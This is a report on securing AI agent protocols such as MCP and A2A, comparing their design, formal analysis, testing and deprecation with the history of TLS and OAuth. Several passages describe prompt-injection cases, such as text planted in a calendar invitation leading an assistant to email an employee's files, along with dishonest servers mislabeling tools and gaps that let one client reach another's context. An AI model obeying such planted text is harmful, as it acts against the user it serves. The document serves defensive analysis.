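A token with the permission `claims:write` lets the employee's assistant file any claim, for any amount, until the token expires. EMILIA Protocol, a vendor in this field, distinguishes whether a client may call a tool at all from whether a particular person approved this call with these inputs. A server has to check both. OAuth permissions settle the first question, but MCP's authorization rules don't cover the second. The difference hardly matters for a calendar lookup but can matter a great deal for a payment.

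Before July, a company also had trouble checking individual calls at its gateway. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, part of the context was in the session, so the gateway had to reconstruct it to decide whether one agent could make one call for one user. Requests now carry that context themselves, and their headers can include chosen inputs such as a claim's amount:

```
Mcp-Param-Amount-Cents: 8400
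```

The amount is in cents because the rules allow whole numbers, text and true-or-false values in these headers but not decimals. A gateway could refuse any claim above 100 dollars, for example, but it couldn't check whether the employee wanted a claim for 84 dollars.

The July release also gives servers a standard way to ask for more input in the middle of a call. The expense server can reply with a question such as "File a claim for $84.00?", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data and the cost of new projects, its head of product said in the Model Context Protocol announcement. But the server still has to trust that a person gave the answer.

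For a server to verify an approval, the approval would need to name the person, the tool, the exact inputs and an expiry time, and come from a party the server already trusts, such as the authorization server. The expense server would then compare the approved inputs with those in the call and refuse the call if they differ. PKCE provides the same kind of binding for authorization codes. Kasselman and colleagues want approvals to go through the authorization server for a similar reason. Even then, the employee might approve a misleading summary, or approve the twentieth request of the day without reading it.

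### Remedies in the protocol and in the host

No single remedy deals with both a dishonest server and an honest server that delivers a stranger's text.

| Remedy | Where it works | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed descriptions | Protocol | Impostors and tampering on the way | A dishonest signer; anything in results |
| Pinned descriptions | Protocol or host | Descriptions that change after approval | Descriptions that were malicious from the start; changed code behind the same description |
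| Declared permissions | Protocol | Careless use of risky tools from honest servers | Servers that lie |
| Verifiable approval | Protocol | Calls the user never approved | Misleading requests; approval by habit |
| Isolation | Host | Access to files and networks the task doesn't need | Misuse of the tools the task does need |
| Policy checks on each call | Host | Dangerous combinations of tools | Mislabelled tools; harm within the policy |
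| User consent | Host | Visible mistakes | Whatever the user doesn't notice |

To pin a description, the host stores a fingerprint of the version that the user approved and asks again if it changes:

```
fingerprint = SHA-256( name + description + input schema )
```

A standard would help by fixing the order and format of the fields, as A2A does for signed agent cards. But honest servers also reword their descriptions, and each change would trigger another prompt.

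Pinning a server's software to one version is another measure, but an incomplete one. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned MCP servers silently downloaded new versions of packages they depended on. An administrator who has reviewed one version may therefore be running code that nobody at their organization has looked at.

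MCP has had something like declared permissions since March 2025. Servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. The default is cautious, since an unlabeled tool counts as destructive, unsafe to repeat and in contact with the outside world. But a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. The maintainers chose to call the labels hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

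Labels that serve only as hints are still useful to a company that runs its own servers, which could skip the approval prompt for tools labeled read-only and require it for the rest. By March 2026 there were five open proposals for new labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitive data. But many servers had no labels, and no client displayed them when it asked for approval. The maintainers suggested asking whether each proposal's value depends on the label being true. If it does, they wrote, the guarantee belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tool.

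A host can use labels in its policy checks without relying on them completely. It could treat a session as contaminated once a tool has returned text from outside, and then require approval for any call that might send data out. In the expense example, reading a stranger's invitation would trigger this rule. The model might still follow the planted instruction and try to email the employee's files, but the host's ordinary code would block the email unless it was approved. The drawback is that the rule would also interrupt the many useful tasks that involve reading outside text and then sending something.

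Isolation doesn't depend on understanding the text. If a local server runs without access to the network or the user's other files, a planted instruction can't give it that access. Isolation would have done little about postmark-mcp, because an email server has to send email. Even a rule limiting its network access to the email provider wouldn't have helped, since the blind copies went out as ordinary mail through that provider.

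Consent works best when it is rare and specific. MCP's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer isolation, while large companies want more labels and control. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server had switched on its read-only mode, which makes many prompts unnecessary by removing the tools that change anything.

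## Can flaws be found before a protocol is deployed?

Most repairs to TLS and OAuth took years to reach users because the faulty version was already in use. Engineers can look for flaws earlier by reading the draft, analysing a mathematical model of the protocol, or testing programs that implement it.

Expert readers need no special tools and can notice almost any kind of flaw. But they tend to read a specification one rule at a time, and many protocol flaws come from features that are safe separately but unsafe together. The text behind the TLS renegotiation attack was public for thirteen years before researchers reported the attack. Formal analysis handles combinations better because a computer can check far more of them than a person can, but it covers only what the model includes. Tests show what real programs do, including mistakes that aren't in the specification, but a program that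 faithfully follows a flawed specification will pass.

### TLS 1.3, analysed in draft

Before TLS 1.3, the TLS working group usually fixed flaws only after someone published an attack. When it began work on TLS 1.3 in spring 2014, it invited researchers to analyse the drafts before release.

Several teams used symbolic analysis, which replaces real messages with abstract ones and assumes that nobody can break the encryption itself. The researchers write rules for what an honest client and server may do at each step. They write more rules for the attacker, who can usually read, change, replay or delete anything on the network. They also write each security goal as an exact statement, such as this simplified one:

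```
if    Alice has finished a handshake with Bob and holds session key K
and   nobody had stolen Bob's long-term key before that moment
then  the attacker never learns K
```

A program then searches for a sequence of steps that makes the statement false. If it finds one, the sequence is an attack on the model and probably on the protocol. If it proves that none exists, the statement holds for any number of simultaneous connections.

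In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled the protocol's tenth draft with a program called Tamarin and proved that it met its main goals. They then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask for a client's certificate late in a connection. With that feature, the protocol no longer guaranteed that a client's signature belonged to the connection on which the server received it, so an attacker could impersonate the client. The fault appeared only when a late request followed a resumed session, and it resembled the triple handshake attack of 2014.

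The eleventh draft made the signature cover the handshake's "Finished" messages, which differ between the two connections. Somebody had already proposed this change in the group's public discussions, but the group didn't know that security depended on it until the analysis showed why.

The standard kept changing, so the proof soon described an outdated version of the protocol. In 2017, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues published a new model for draft 21 in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*. The work took about three months, most of it spent writing intermediate statements that broke the proofs into manageable pieces. With those in place, proving everything took about a week on a machine with a lot of memory, and one proof ran to almost a million lines. The team also published an annotated copy of the draft showing which parts the model covered.

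In *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*, Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi analysed draft 18 with another program, ProVerif. Unlike the Tamarin models, theirs covered attempts to make the parties use weak cryptography or TLS 1.2, but they left out late client certificates, which the Tamarin models covered.

### What the proofs left out

The TLS 1.3 draft listed eight security properties, and Cremers and colleagues modelled six. They did not model whether the protocol hides the parties' identities or protects against downgrades. Modelling downgrades would have required including older versions of TLS and allowing for encryption that can be broken.

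Their work on draft 21 also exposed a problem outside the list. A server may ask for a client's certificate, reject it without telling the client, and continue the connection. If the server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log, a client that believes it has logged in could send confidential data that ends up in the log. The working group decided not to change this in TLS 1.3, so an application that needs confirmation has to get it in its own messages. As with renegotiation in 2009, safety depends on application developers knowing what TLS doesn't guarantee.

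In April 2019, eight months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron) reported a flaw in a mode that replaces certificates with a secret key agreed in advance. Each machine treats a correct answer as proof that it has reached its partner, because only the two of them should have the key. But a machine that uses the same key as both client and server can complete a handshake with itself and mistake that for a connection to its partner. Drucker and Gueron attributed the flaw to TLS not requiring every message to explicitly identify its sender.

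In *selfie attack*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Kobeissi (2019) argued that earlier formal work had unsurprisingly missed the Selfie attack, which tricks a party into connecting to itself. Researchers, Kobeissi among them, had concentrated on more damaging attacks. Their proofs remained valid for the statements they covered. The IETF later published a standard way to prepare the pre-shared keys involved, with an appendix on Selfie. The standard lets the parties mix their identities into the key, so that a party's connection to itself fails.

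The models contained only clients, servers and an attacker, so they also couldn't have predicted that some middleboxes and printers would break on TLS 1.3. Engineers found those faults by turning on draft versions of the protocol in real browsers.

### How the IETF now arranges analysis

The TLS working group has since set up a standing panel of specialists, the Formal Analysis Triage Team, to advise on which changes need formal analysis. The team's membership is public, its discussions are private, and each draft has one contact person, according to the IETF's *TLS FATT* slides. The IETF TLS Working Group explains that the team's advice can range from "nothing required" to updating a pen-and-paper proof or building a model with a particular tool. The working group may accept, change or reject that advice.

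The panel advises on the analysis but doesn't have to do it, so a draft may still depend on finding a willing researcher. The IETF's *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (2026), a draft by an individual contributor, lists complaints from a team that did such an analysis. They include trouble contacting the panel, slow replies, and the risk of other IETF groups changing TLS without going through the panel.

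MCP's proposal procedure has no comparable step. Authors must describe the security implications of a change, but nobody has to decide whether the change needs outside analysis.

### OAuth and its banking profile

Researchers formally analyzed OAuth only after companies had widely adopted it. Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* in 2016, four years after the standard was published. They used a single model that covered all four OAuth grants and included web browsers as well as dishonest applications and authorization servers. While trying to prove that an attacker couldn't reach a user's data, log in as the user or interfere with the user's session, they found new attacks, including the mix-up attack. They proposed fixes and proved that the fixed version met all three goals. Fett later co-wrote the issuer check that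 MCP adopted in 2026.

Banks use FAPI, a stricter selection of OAuth's options developed by the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. In 2019 Fett, Pedram Hosseyni and Küsters analysed FAPI and found serious attacks, although it combined several measures meant to strengthen OAuth. Some of those measures didn't protect against attacks as their designers had intended. The foundation then brought researchers at the University of Stuttgart into the work on FAPI 2.0, so the working group could correct flaws while it was still writing the standard.

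Hosseyni, Küsters and Tim Würtele of the Stuttgart group also found the audience flaw, made public in early 2025, that let an attacker reuse an application's signed statement of identity. The standards allowed several addresses as the statement's audience, and a dishonest server could supply an honest server's address.

The fix is to accept only one value, the authorization server's issuer name. The final FAPI 2.0 security profile, from February 2025, requires servers to do this. The IETF's OAuth working group began revising RFC 7523, which defines these statements, and its planned update to RFC 9700 also covers the flaw.

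Researchers had already analysed FAPI, but the flaw still affected it. A modeller has to choose one reading of an ambiguous text, so a proof can cover a safe reading while developers implement an unsafe one.

### Eleven principles for agent protocols

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applied formal analysis to five agent protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Negotiation Protocol (ANP), and two that share the initials ACP, labeled ACP-Cap and ACP-Client. ACP-Client connects code editors to coding agents.

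Researchers collected each protocol's rules, recorded the strength of each one, and converted them into models in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. For MCP, they collected 37 rules from eight documents. A program then explored every state each small model could reach and checked whether any state broke a security principle.

Zheng and Zhang wrote the eleven principles themselves:

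- Every agent has a verifiable identity.
- Signatures tie tools and skills to the agent that declares them.
- Agents don't pass on more authority than they hold.
- Outside text can't change an agent's controlling instructions.
- Sensitive actions need explicit consent.
- Every operation leaves an audit record.
- Errors lead to the safest behaviour.
- Credentials end when a session closes.
- Messages have a defined structure.
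- Rules cover every stage of a session.
- Security survives when protocols are combined.

Across the 55 pairings of protocol and principle, they report 33 violations. They don't give a separate count for each protocol, except that ACP-Cap, which they consider the closest to complete, failed four of the seven principles they checked for it. The total mixes different kinds of shortcoming, which they label separately:

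| Kind of shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| The protocol requires it, but software doesn't do it | MCP servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, but the reference library didn't |
| The protocol only recommends it | MCP advises servers to enforce token expiry |
| The protocol doesn't mention it | A2A sets no limit on the authority an agent passes on |
| A whole part of the protocol is too thin | ANP barely defines its message format |

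Only the top row describes a broken rule. Some of the other violations depend on whether a reader accepts the principle. The one on passing on authority has this form:

```
for any two different agents A and B:
    what A delegates to B  must be a subset of  what A originally held
```

Taken literally, this principle would stop the travel agency's agent from passing the employee's hotel permission to the booking agent, because the agency didn't hold that permission at the start. Hassan's chain of narrowing grants allows the agent to pass it on. A model checker can show that a protocol breaks a principle, but people still have to decide whether the principle is right.

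Zheng and Zhang's most useful result comes from five models in which protocols share a connecting program. Of the 21 rules they checked, 20 failed. Suppose an assistant reads a calendar through MCP and hands a claim to the accounts agent through A2A. Text from the calendar could change what the assistant asks the accounts agent to do, and neither protocol's rules cover the program in the middle. All five rules checked in the model where one MCP server passes requests to another failed, and companies already use that arrangement widely. The models assume that planted text always succeeds, so they show what an attack could lead to but not how often one would work.

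The pair also ran 42 tests on real libraries and servers. They report that the tests confirmed some violations, but they are withholding the details until maintainers have had time to respond. Their models contained only two or three agents and two permissions, so a principle that held might still fail in a larger system. The findings also apply to particular protocol versions. For example, MCP's July 2026 release removed protocol sessions, so the principle about ending credentials when a session closes no longer applies to MCP in the same way.

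### A2A with every safeguard on

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for security gaps in A2A 1.0 using only its rules as evidence. They assumed that everyone obeyed every MUST and SHOULD and switched on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards, so careless developers cannot explain any of the findings. They counted a gap only if it broke a security goal stated in the specification and no rule of any strength prevented it.

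The system used Anthropic's Claude models for most of the work, and people checked the results between stages. It broke the specification into 929 statements and built a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, covering a task from agent discovery to the end of the work. It then looked for missing checks and tested each suspected gap against the specification's text.

Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. The 11 are guarantees that A2A 1.0 doesn't give:

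| Stage | Missing guarantee | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | An agent really has the skills on its card | Private data, correct results |
| Discovery | The key behind a card's signature deserves trust | Private data |
| Starting a task | Only its owner can use a conversation's stored context | Private data, correct results |
| Carrying it out | Live updates stop when access ends | Private data |
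| Carrying it out | Results sent in pieces arrive intact | Correct results |
| Carrying it out | A permission check still holds when the action happens | Private data, correct results |
| Carrying it out | The address for notifications belongs to the client | Private data, availability |
| Pausing for input | Requests for more authority stay within the task | Private data, correct results |
| Pausing for input | The original user's identity travels down the chain | Private data |
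| Pausing for input | Agents can't end up waiting for one another in a circle | Availability |
| Pausing for input | A paused task eventually ends | Availability |

The clearest fault is that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for the context that links several tasks into one conversation. Another authenticated client that knew the context's identifier could get answers based on someone else's history, or add material that distorts later answers. The proposed fix is to record who created each context and refuse access to other clients unless the owner has agreed to share it. The published text of MCP's Tasks extension omitted a similar access check, although the accepted proposal required it.

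The identity finding confirms the problem faced by the hotel chain at the end of a line of agents. Each agent can identify only its immediate caller, so a request for more authority can reach the employee without showing which agent made it. Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed record of the whole line of agents, and credentials that work only for the party and service they were made for.

The finding about skills is less clearly a flaw in the protocol. A TLS certificate doesn't show that a shop is honest either, and companies usually judge a supplier by contract and reputation. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that third parties sign statements about an agent's skills, but concede that these wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves on a given task.

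The team also built separate formal models for these three findings. Each model included A2A's existing protections but still violated the security goal until the team added the proposed repair. They haven't done this for the other eight findings, and they leave compatibility with existing A2A software to future work. They reported the context and identity gaps to the A2A project, and they write that its steering committee is working with them on changes to the specification.

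The system's published F1 score of 84.6% doesn't account for flaws it missed. F1 normally combines false alarms with missed flaws, but the researchers could compare the system only with their own review of its candidates. On a separate benchmark of 14 older protocols, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, so its maps of a protocol can be incomplete.

But a complete run cost only about $41, and a person could check each finding in 15 minutes or less, so a project could repeat the analysis for every draft. By contrast, an earlier project on mobile-phone standards needed about 2,800 hours of expert annotation. The team also tried a simpler approach, giving the specification to Claude Opus 4.6 and asking it for attacks, but existing rules already prevented all nine it suggested. Newer models may do better, but somebody would still have to check each suggestion against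 the text.

### MCP's conformance rule

MCP has chosen to rely on testing. Its July 2026 release was the first to require conformance tests as part of the proposal process, according to Carleton (2026), an engineer at Anthropic who was to speak about the tests that September. The rule, SEP-2484, applies to proposals that change behaviour another program can observe. Such a proposal can't become final until the project has:

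1. a test scenario for the proposal;
2. a file that matches every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal to a test, or gives a reason for leaving it out;
3. a reference implementation that passes the scenario.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers explain in the proposal that a reference implementation shows only one way to read the text. A developer working in another programming language may read it differently, and tests reveal the disagreement. Writing the tests can also expose vague rules while they are still easy to change. The file listing what the tests omit helps reviewers, who are likely to question a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions.

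Such tests can catch faults like the one in TLS servers that disconnected when a client offered an unfamiliar version. Offering a made-up version would have exposed the fault before release. The tests also work for MCP's issuer check, because a tester can send a client the wrong issuer name and see whether it stops.

Tests are weaker where a rule concerns something the messages don't show. A tester can't see whether a host displayed a tool's inputs to the user or whether a person clicked "yes". The maintainers also exempt advice on hardening software from testing, and the proposal requires only the security tests that a proposal's own MUSTs call for.

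Some requirements excluded from conformance tests may be testable. The conformance file for Tasks listed the access check that the proposal requires but excluded it from testing. The stated reason was that the messages don't show whether a server made the check. But a tester with two accounts could request one account's task while logged in as the other and see whether the server refuses.

Test scores can also mislead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires a 100% pass rate for its top rank of code libraries, but the rules exclude tests that are pending, skipped, disputed or for experimental features. Even a perfect library doesn't protect a server whose operator has switched off the login. Carleton's talk was due to introduce a hosted service that lets operators test running clients and servers, which would help them catch this problem if they use it.

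Conformance tests cannot detect a guarantee missing from the specification. For example, a test written from A2A 1.0 would pass a server that let one client access another's stored context, because no rule in the specification forbids it.

### The part without a specification

The TLS researchers could write down what they wanted to prove, such as that two parties share a key and nobody else knows it. For an assistant, the corresponding goal might be to file only the claims the employee wants. But there is no agreed formal description of what the employee wants, or of how a language model turns text into a choice of tool.

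As a substitute, Zheng and Zhang's principle on prompts requires that outside text can't modify an agent's controlling instructions, which a model checker can test as a change of state. But the language model can follow an instruction planted in a calendar invitation instead of the controlling instructions, even if those haven't changed.

Researchers can avoid describing the language model's behavior by assuming that it may request any tool with any input at any moment. They then prove properties of only the ordinary code around it. Such a proof could show, for example, that the host never sends a claim without an approval that matches the claim's exact contents. That result would hold however badly the model behaved, but it wouldn't show that the employee had read the claim before approving it.

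## How can a deployed design be fixed?

Some flaws get through analysis and testing, as the Selfie flaw did in TLS 1.3, so a protocol also needs a way to change once people depend on it.

The easiest repair is to add a field that old software ignores. Updated and old programs can then keep working together while the repair spreads, as they did when PKCE was added to OAuth. This works only if old software ignores unknown fields, a behavior that GREASE is meant to preserve. Usually both sides have to update before either is safer. An updated program also needs a way to tell whether the other side has updated, as the repairs to TLS renegotiation and PKCE showed.

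A best-practice document such as RFC 9700 doesn't change any software by itself. It works when someone can enforce it. For example, a bank can refuse to connect to partners who ignore it, or a protocol specification can turn its advice into a MUST, as MCP did with the issuer check.

A new version can drop the faulty feature, as TLS 1.3 dropped renegotiation. But the old version usually stays in use for years with the flaw still in it, so updated parties need protection against attackers who try to make them fall back to it.

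To end that period, the dominant clients have to refuse the old version. This works only if most people use one of a few clients, the makers can update those clients remotely, and so few servers still depend on the old version that users won't switch to a competitor that accepts it. Browser makers met all three conditions when they retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

### How browsers retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1

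TLS 1.0 dates from 1999 and TLS 1.1 from 2006. Both rely on MD5 and SHA-1, fingerprinting functions that researchers have since learned to defeat, and neither supports the encryption methods that engineers now recommend. In 2011 researchers demonstrated BEAST, an attack that could recover cookies from TLS 1.0 connections. Site owners still had little reason to turn off the old versions, since doing so brought no visible benefit and could lose them visitors with old devices.

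On 15 October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Few connections still used these versions. The companies reported about 1.2% in Firefox, 0.5% in Chrome and under 0.36% in Safari. Because all four acted together, people who disliked the change couldn't avoid it by switching to another major browser.

The share of connections that used old versions of TLS understates the problem for site owners, because people do most of their browsing on a few well-run sites. Microsoft's announcement cited a survey in which 94% of sites supported TLS 1.2, so about 6% would have stopped working. In March 2020, the internet services company Netcraft counted more than 850,000 sites that still used the old versions after 17 months' notice.

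Firefox dropped them that month, but Mozilla soon turned them back on because some government sites with information about COVID-19 needed them. Google and Microsoft postponed their own changes. Firefox dropped the old versions again at the end of June, and Chrome followed in July.

The IETF formally banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021 with RFC 8996, by Kathleen Moriarty and Stephen Farrell. Browsers had already been blocking both versions for months. The RFC mattered more for mail servers, payment systems and other software that browser makers don't control, and it amended dozens of older RFCs that still allowed the old versions.

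In 2024 more than a quarter of the popular sites in the SSL Pulse survey still accepted the outdated TLS 1.0. This does little harm to people with current browsers, which won't use it. In the renegotiation case, by contrast, people with updated browsers still depended on each site's owner to fix the server.

### What MCP removed in July 2026

Until the July 2026 release, every MCP connection opened with a handshake in which the client and server agreed on a protocol version and listed their optional features. A web server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request.

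The main motive for the change was operational. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) explains that a large service spreads requests over many machines, but only one machine held a given session. Operators had to send each client back to the same machine, and if that machine failed, the session was lost.

Sessions also never had a fixed meaning. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open for as long as they ran. If an expense server stored a half-finished claim in the session, the draft would be lost before ChatGPT's next call, while two conversations in a desktop program could edit the same draft. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar hazard, in which instructions from one conversation influence another.

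Some servers had a flaw much like the one in TLS renegotiation. According to Alexander, the official Python library looked up a session by its identifier alone, without checking that the sender was the user who had opened it. Any other logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. Without sessions, the server has to authenticate and authorize every request separately, and Hefner and Roth require this with a MUST.

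The change also created new work for developers:

- **Visible identifiers.** The identifiers, or handles, that now stand in for sessions end up in chat logs and in the prompts of other agents, where session identifiers didn't. Where a server has no login to check them against, Alexander advises giving them at least 128 random bits and an expiry time.
- **State held by the client.** When a server pauses a call to ask the user something, it can hand its notes to the client and get them back with the answer. The client could alter them in between. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, tells developers to sign the notes and tie them to the user, the request and an expiry time.
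- **Repeated requests.** If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again as a new one. An expense server that had already filed the claim could file it twice unless it recognises the repeat. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists retries and protection against duplicates among the jobs that the release moved out of the protocol.

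The maintainers considered keeping the old features as options. Hefner and Roth rejected an optional handshake because every client and server would have had to build and test two ways of working. Alexander rejected optional sessions because a client couldn't know in advance which servers used them. A server could vary its tool list between sessions, so an assistant with many helper agents had to fetch every list again for each helper.

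Sessions were therefore removed in one step, with no notice period. To estimate the damage, Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. It found no use of session identifiers in 90% of them, and another 6.3% contained only routine set-up code. About 2.5% stored application data by session, 0.7% used sessions to route traffic, and 0.5% tied login data to sessions. The sample excluded companies' private servers, which are probably more likely to use sessions because they do more complicated work.

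### Notice before the next removal

The same release introduced a policy that sets a timetable for later removals. Before that, the maintainers handled each case separately. For example, they added support for sending several requests in one batch in March 2025 and removed it that June. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that became the policy, at a March 2026 meeting in New York, large companies that used MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt".

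Each feature is now Active, Deprecated or Removed. The maintainers can deprecate a feature if another one has replaced it, if it carries a security risk that they can't fix in place, or if almost nobody uses it. They have to describe how to migrate, and any replacement must already be part of the protocol. The feature then stays for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. After that the Core Maintainers may remove it, but they don't have to.

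The notice period can shrink to 90 days if a flaw cannot be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or somebody has published an advisory about it. Ninety days is a short time for software in the field, since the renegotiation repair took a hundred days just to become an RFC.

The project keeps a public list, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*. In the July release it contained:

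| Feature | What it did | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Told a server which folders to work in | July 2027 |
| Sampling | Let a server use the host's language model | July 2027 |
| Logging | Sent a server's logs to the client | July 2027 |
| Dynamic client registration | Let unknown applications register themselves | July 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE | The original way to reach servers on the web | Three months after the policy became final |

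Two of these, Roots and Sampling, clearly affect security. *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) explains that Roots only informed a server about folders and didn't confine it to them, so developers could mistake it for access control. Sampling left unclear whether the server or the host had to guard against planted instructions.

The new deprecation system has some gaps and inconsistencies. The Model Context Protocol release announcement gives the HTTP+SSE method another year, not three months. The policy requires a formal proposal for each deprecation, but the list cites only an ordinary text edit as the basis for deprecating dynamic registration. The maintainers also haven't settled how long the official libraries must support old protocol versions. A developer who updates rarely could therefore go from a library version that predates a deprecation warning to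 one that no longer has the feature.

MCP's deprecation policy covers the protocol but not the tools that servers offer. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, notes that MCP's public directory of servers lets an owner mark a whole server as deprecated, but not a single tool. The directory also has no field for a closing date. The usual checks for incompatible changes miss even an honest rewording of a tool's description.

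### When old and new software meet

Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) calls versions from July 2026 onwards "modern" and earlier ones "legacy". Modern software agrees on a version like this:

1. The client puts its preferred version in every request. On the web it also puts the version in a header, and the two must match.
2. If the server supports that version, it answers normally.
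3. If not, it returns an error that lists the versions it does support.
4. The client picks one that both sides know and tries again, or tells the user that none exists.

A server that received a request for a future version might answer:

```
"error": {
  "code": -32022,
  "message": "Unsupported protocol version",
  "data": { "supported": ["2026-07-28"], "requested": "2027-06-30" }
}
```

Legacy software doesn't know this procedure, so somebody has to support both:

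| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modern only | Legacy only | Fails, sometimes without a clear error |
| Legacy only | Modern only | Fails, and the client has no way to move up |
| Both | Legacy or modern | Works |
| Legacy or modern | Both | Works |

A client that supports both modern and old servers sends a modern request first. If the reply isn't one that a modern server would give, the client falls back to the old handshake. This resembles the browser fallback that made POODLE dangerous, but the official TypeScript library is more careful about deciding that a server is old. According to its Model Context Protocol guide, the client doesn't fall back after a refused login, a server crash, or a timeout from a web server. TLS also stops outsiders on the network from forging the reply.

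### Uptake in the official libraries

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers announced that the four top-ranked official libraries, for TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, supported the new version on the day of its release, and that the Rust library had a test version. GitHub (2026) had updated its own MCP server five days before the release. The foundation that runs MCP reported in *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* that cloud companies and tool makers had shipped support within days.

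Programs can keep using the old protocol even after their library supports the new version. In the TypeScript library, ordinary clients and servers use the old protocol until their developer opts in to the new one. The developer also has to turn on the July authorization checks, including part of the issuer check, but these then protect connections that use older versions too. Monthly download figures are therefore a poor measure of how many connections have the repairs.

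Python developers get more by default. The Python client tries the new version first and falls back if the server is old. Its deprecation warnings use a category that Python shows everywhere, instead of the usual one, which most programs hide. But although MCP has required servers since June 2025 to check that a token was meant for them, the library does this only if the developer sets an option. Otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the developer's own code must do it. Version 3.0 will turn the library's check on by default.

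Companies that run both the clients and the servers can update the clients first. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that many companies don't control every client, so their servers need to support both versions for a while.

### Servers that fail or lag

Some local servers mishandle the first modern request. Those built with the official Rust library exit when anything arrives before the old handshake, and others never reply, so the client waits until it times out. The TypeScript library works around the exits by starting a spare copy of the server, testing it and then discarding it. The Model Context Protocol project's debugging tool uses the old handshake by default, partly to avoid the long waits.

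These failures resemble those of the TLS servers that dropped TLS 1.3 connections, but they are easier to justify because the old MCP text required the handshake to come first, and a server that rejected anything else was enforcing that rule. Other servers don't enforce it. In *Day 14 MCP 支援 X？*, part of a Taiwanese developer's series of experiments, mikewang (2026) asked the official file server for its tools before the handshake and got all 14 with no error. Servers like this may answer a modern request under the old rules, so a client can't be sure that an answer means the server has updated.

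The OpenAI forum thread *Connector OAuth succeeds but MCP discovery fails* describes another kind of failure. Users could log in to the service through OpenAI's connector, but the connector then rejected the server's self-description, calling it "inconsistent". The server ran the November 2025 version, and its developer had added a homemade reply to the new discovery request. That reply listed only the November 2025 version. This mixture of old and new may have caused the rejection. The thread ends with a note that the problem was resolved, but it doesn't give the cause.

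In August 2026, Lane counted 20,359 servers in the public directory and found that 59.5% had published only one version. Only about 1.5% had ever used the directory's deprecation status. The first figure suggests that many owners aren't following each release closely. It doesn't prove neglect, because some servers were new and an owner can update a web server without publishing a new entry.

### Who hears about a fault that belongs to no product?

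When somebody reports a fault in a product, the vendor issues a patch, and customers can look up which versions to replace in the CVE catalogue. No single vendor can fix a fault in a specification, and the specification's maintainers may not know every vendor that needs to change its products.

The IETF asks people to report a flaw in a product to its vendor and a flaw in a protocol to the responsible working group. If that group no longer exists, or the finder wants to start privately, they can write to a dedicated mailbox. Working groups discuss their documents on public lists, so a flaw stays secret only until repair work begins there. Ray and Dispensa initially avoided this exposure by taking the renegotiation flaw to a private group. For a minor error in a published RFC, the IETF can record an erratum instead of writing a new RFC.

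A flaw may also affect documents from several standards bodies, as the fault in OAuth's signed identity statements did. Each body then corrects its own documents on its own schedule.

MCP's maintainers take private reports through GitHub. They write both the specification and the official libraries, so they can change the text and the most widely used code together. Mindgard reported the missing access check in the Tasks extension to them within days of the release. But the maintainers also decide whether a report describes a fault. In the dispute with OX Security over configured commands, for example, Anthropic called the behaviour expected, so the maker of each affected product had to find its own fix.

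A2A's handling of such reports is less tested, though its steering committee has started working on the gaps that Lotfi and colleagues reported. A2A also publishes official libraries, but companies build agents with many other frameworks, and their developers would have to notice the new text themselves.

### How long the repairs took

| Flaw | Became public | Repair specified | Evidence of adoption |
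|---|---|---|---|
| TLS renegotiation | 2009 | 2010 | 72% of popular sites in April 2012 |
| OAuth 1.0 session fixation | 2009 | 2009 | Large providers suspended OAuth at once; one login product still had the flaw over seven years later |
| TLS 1.0's weak encryption (BEAST) | 2011 | 2006, in TLS 1.1 | Major browsers refused TLS 1.0 from 2020; over a quarter of popular sites still accepted it in 2024 |
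| SSL 3 (POODLE) | 2014 | 1999, in TLS 1.0 | Browsers dropped SSL 3 at once; over 10% of surveyed sites kept it in late 2017 |
| OAuth mix-up | 2016 | 2022 | 11 of 18 integration platforms vulnerable to a form of it in 2025 |
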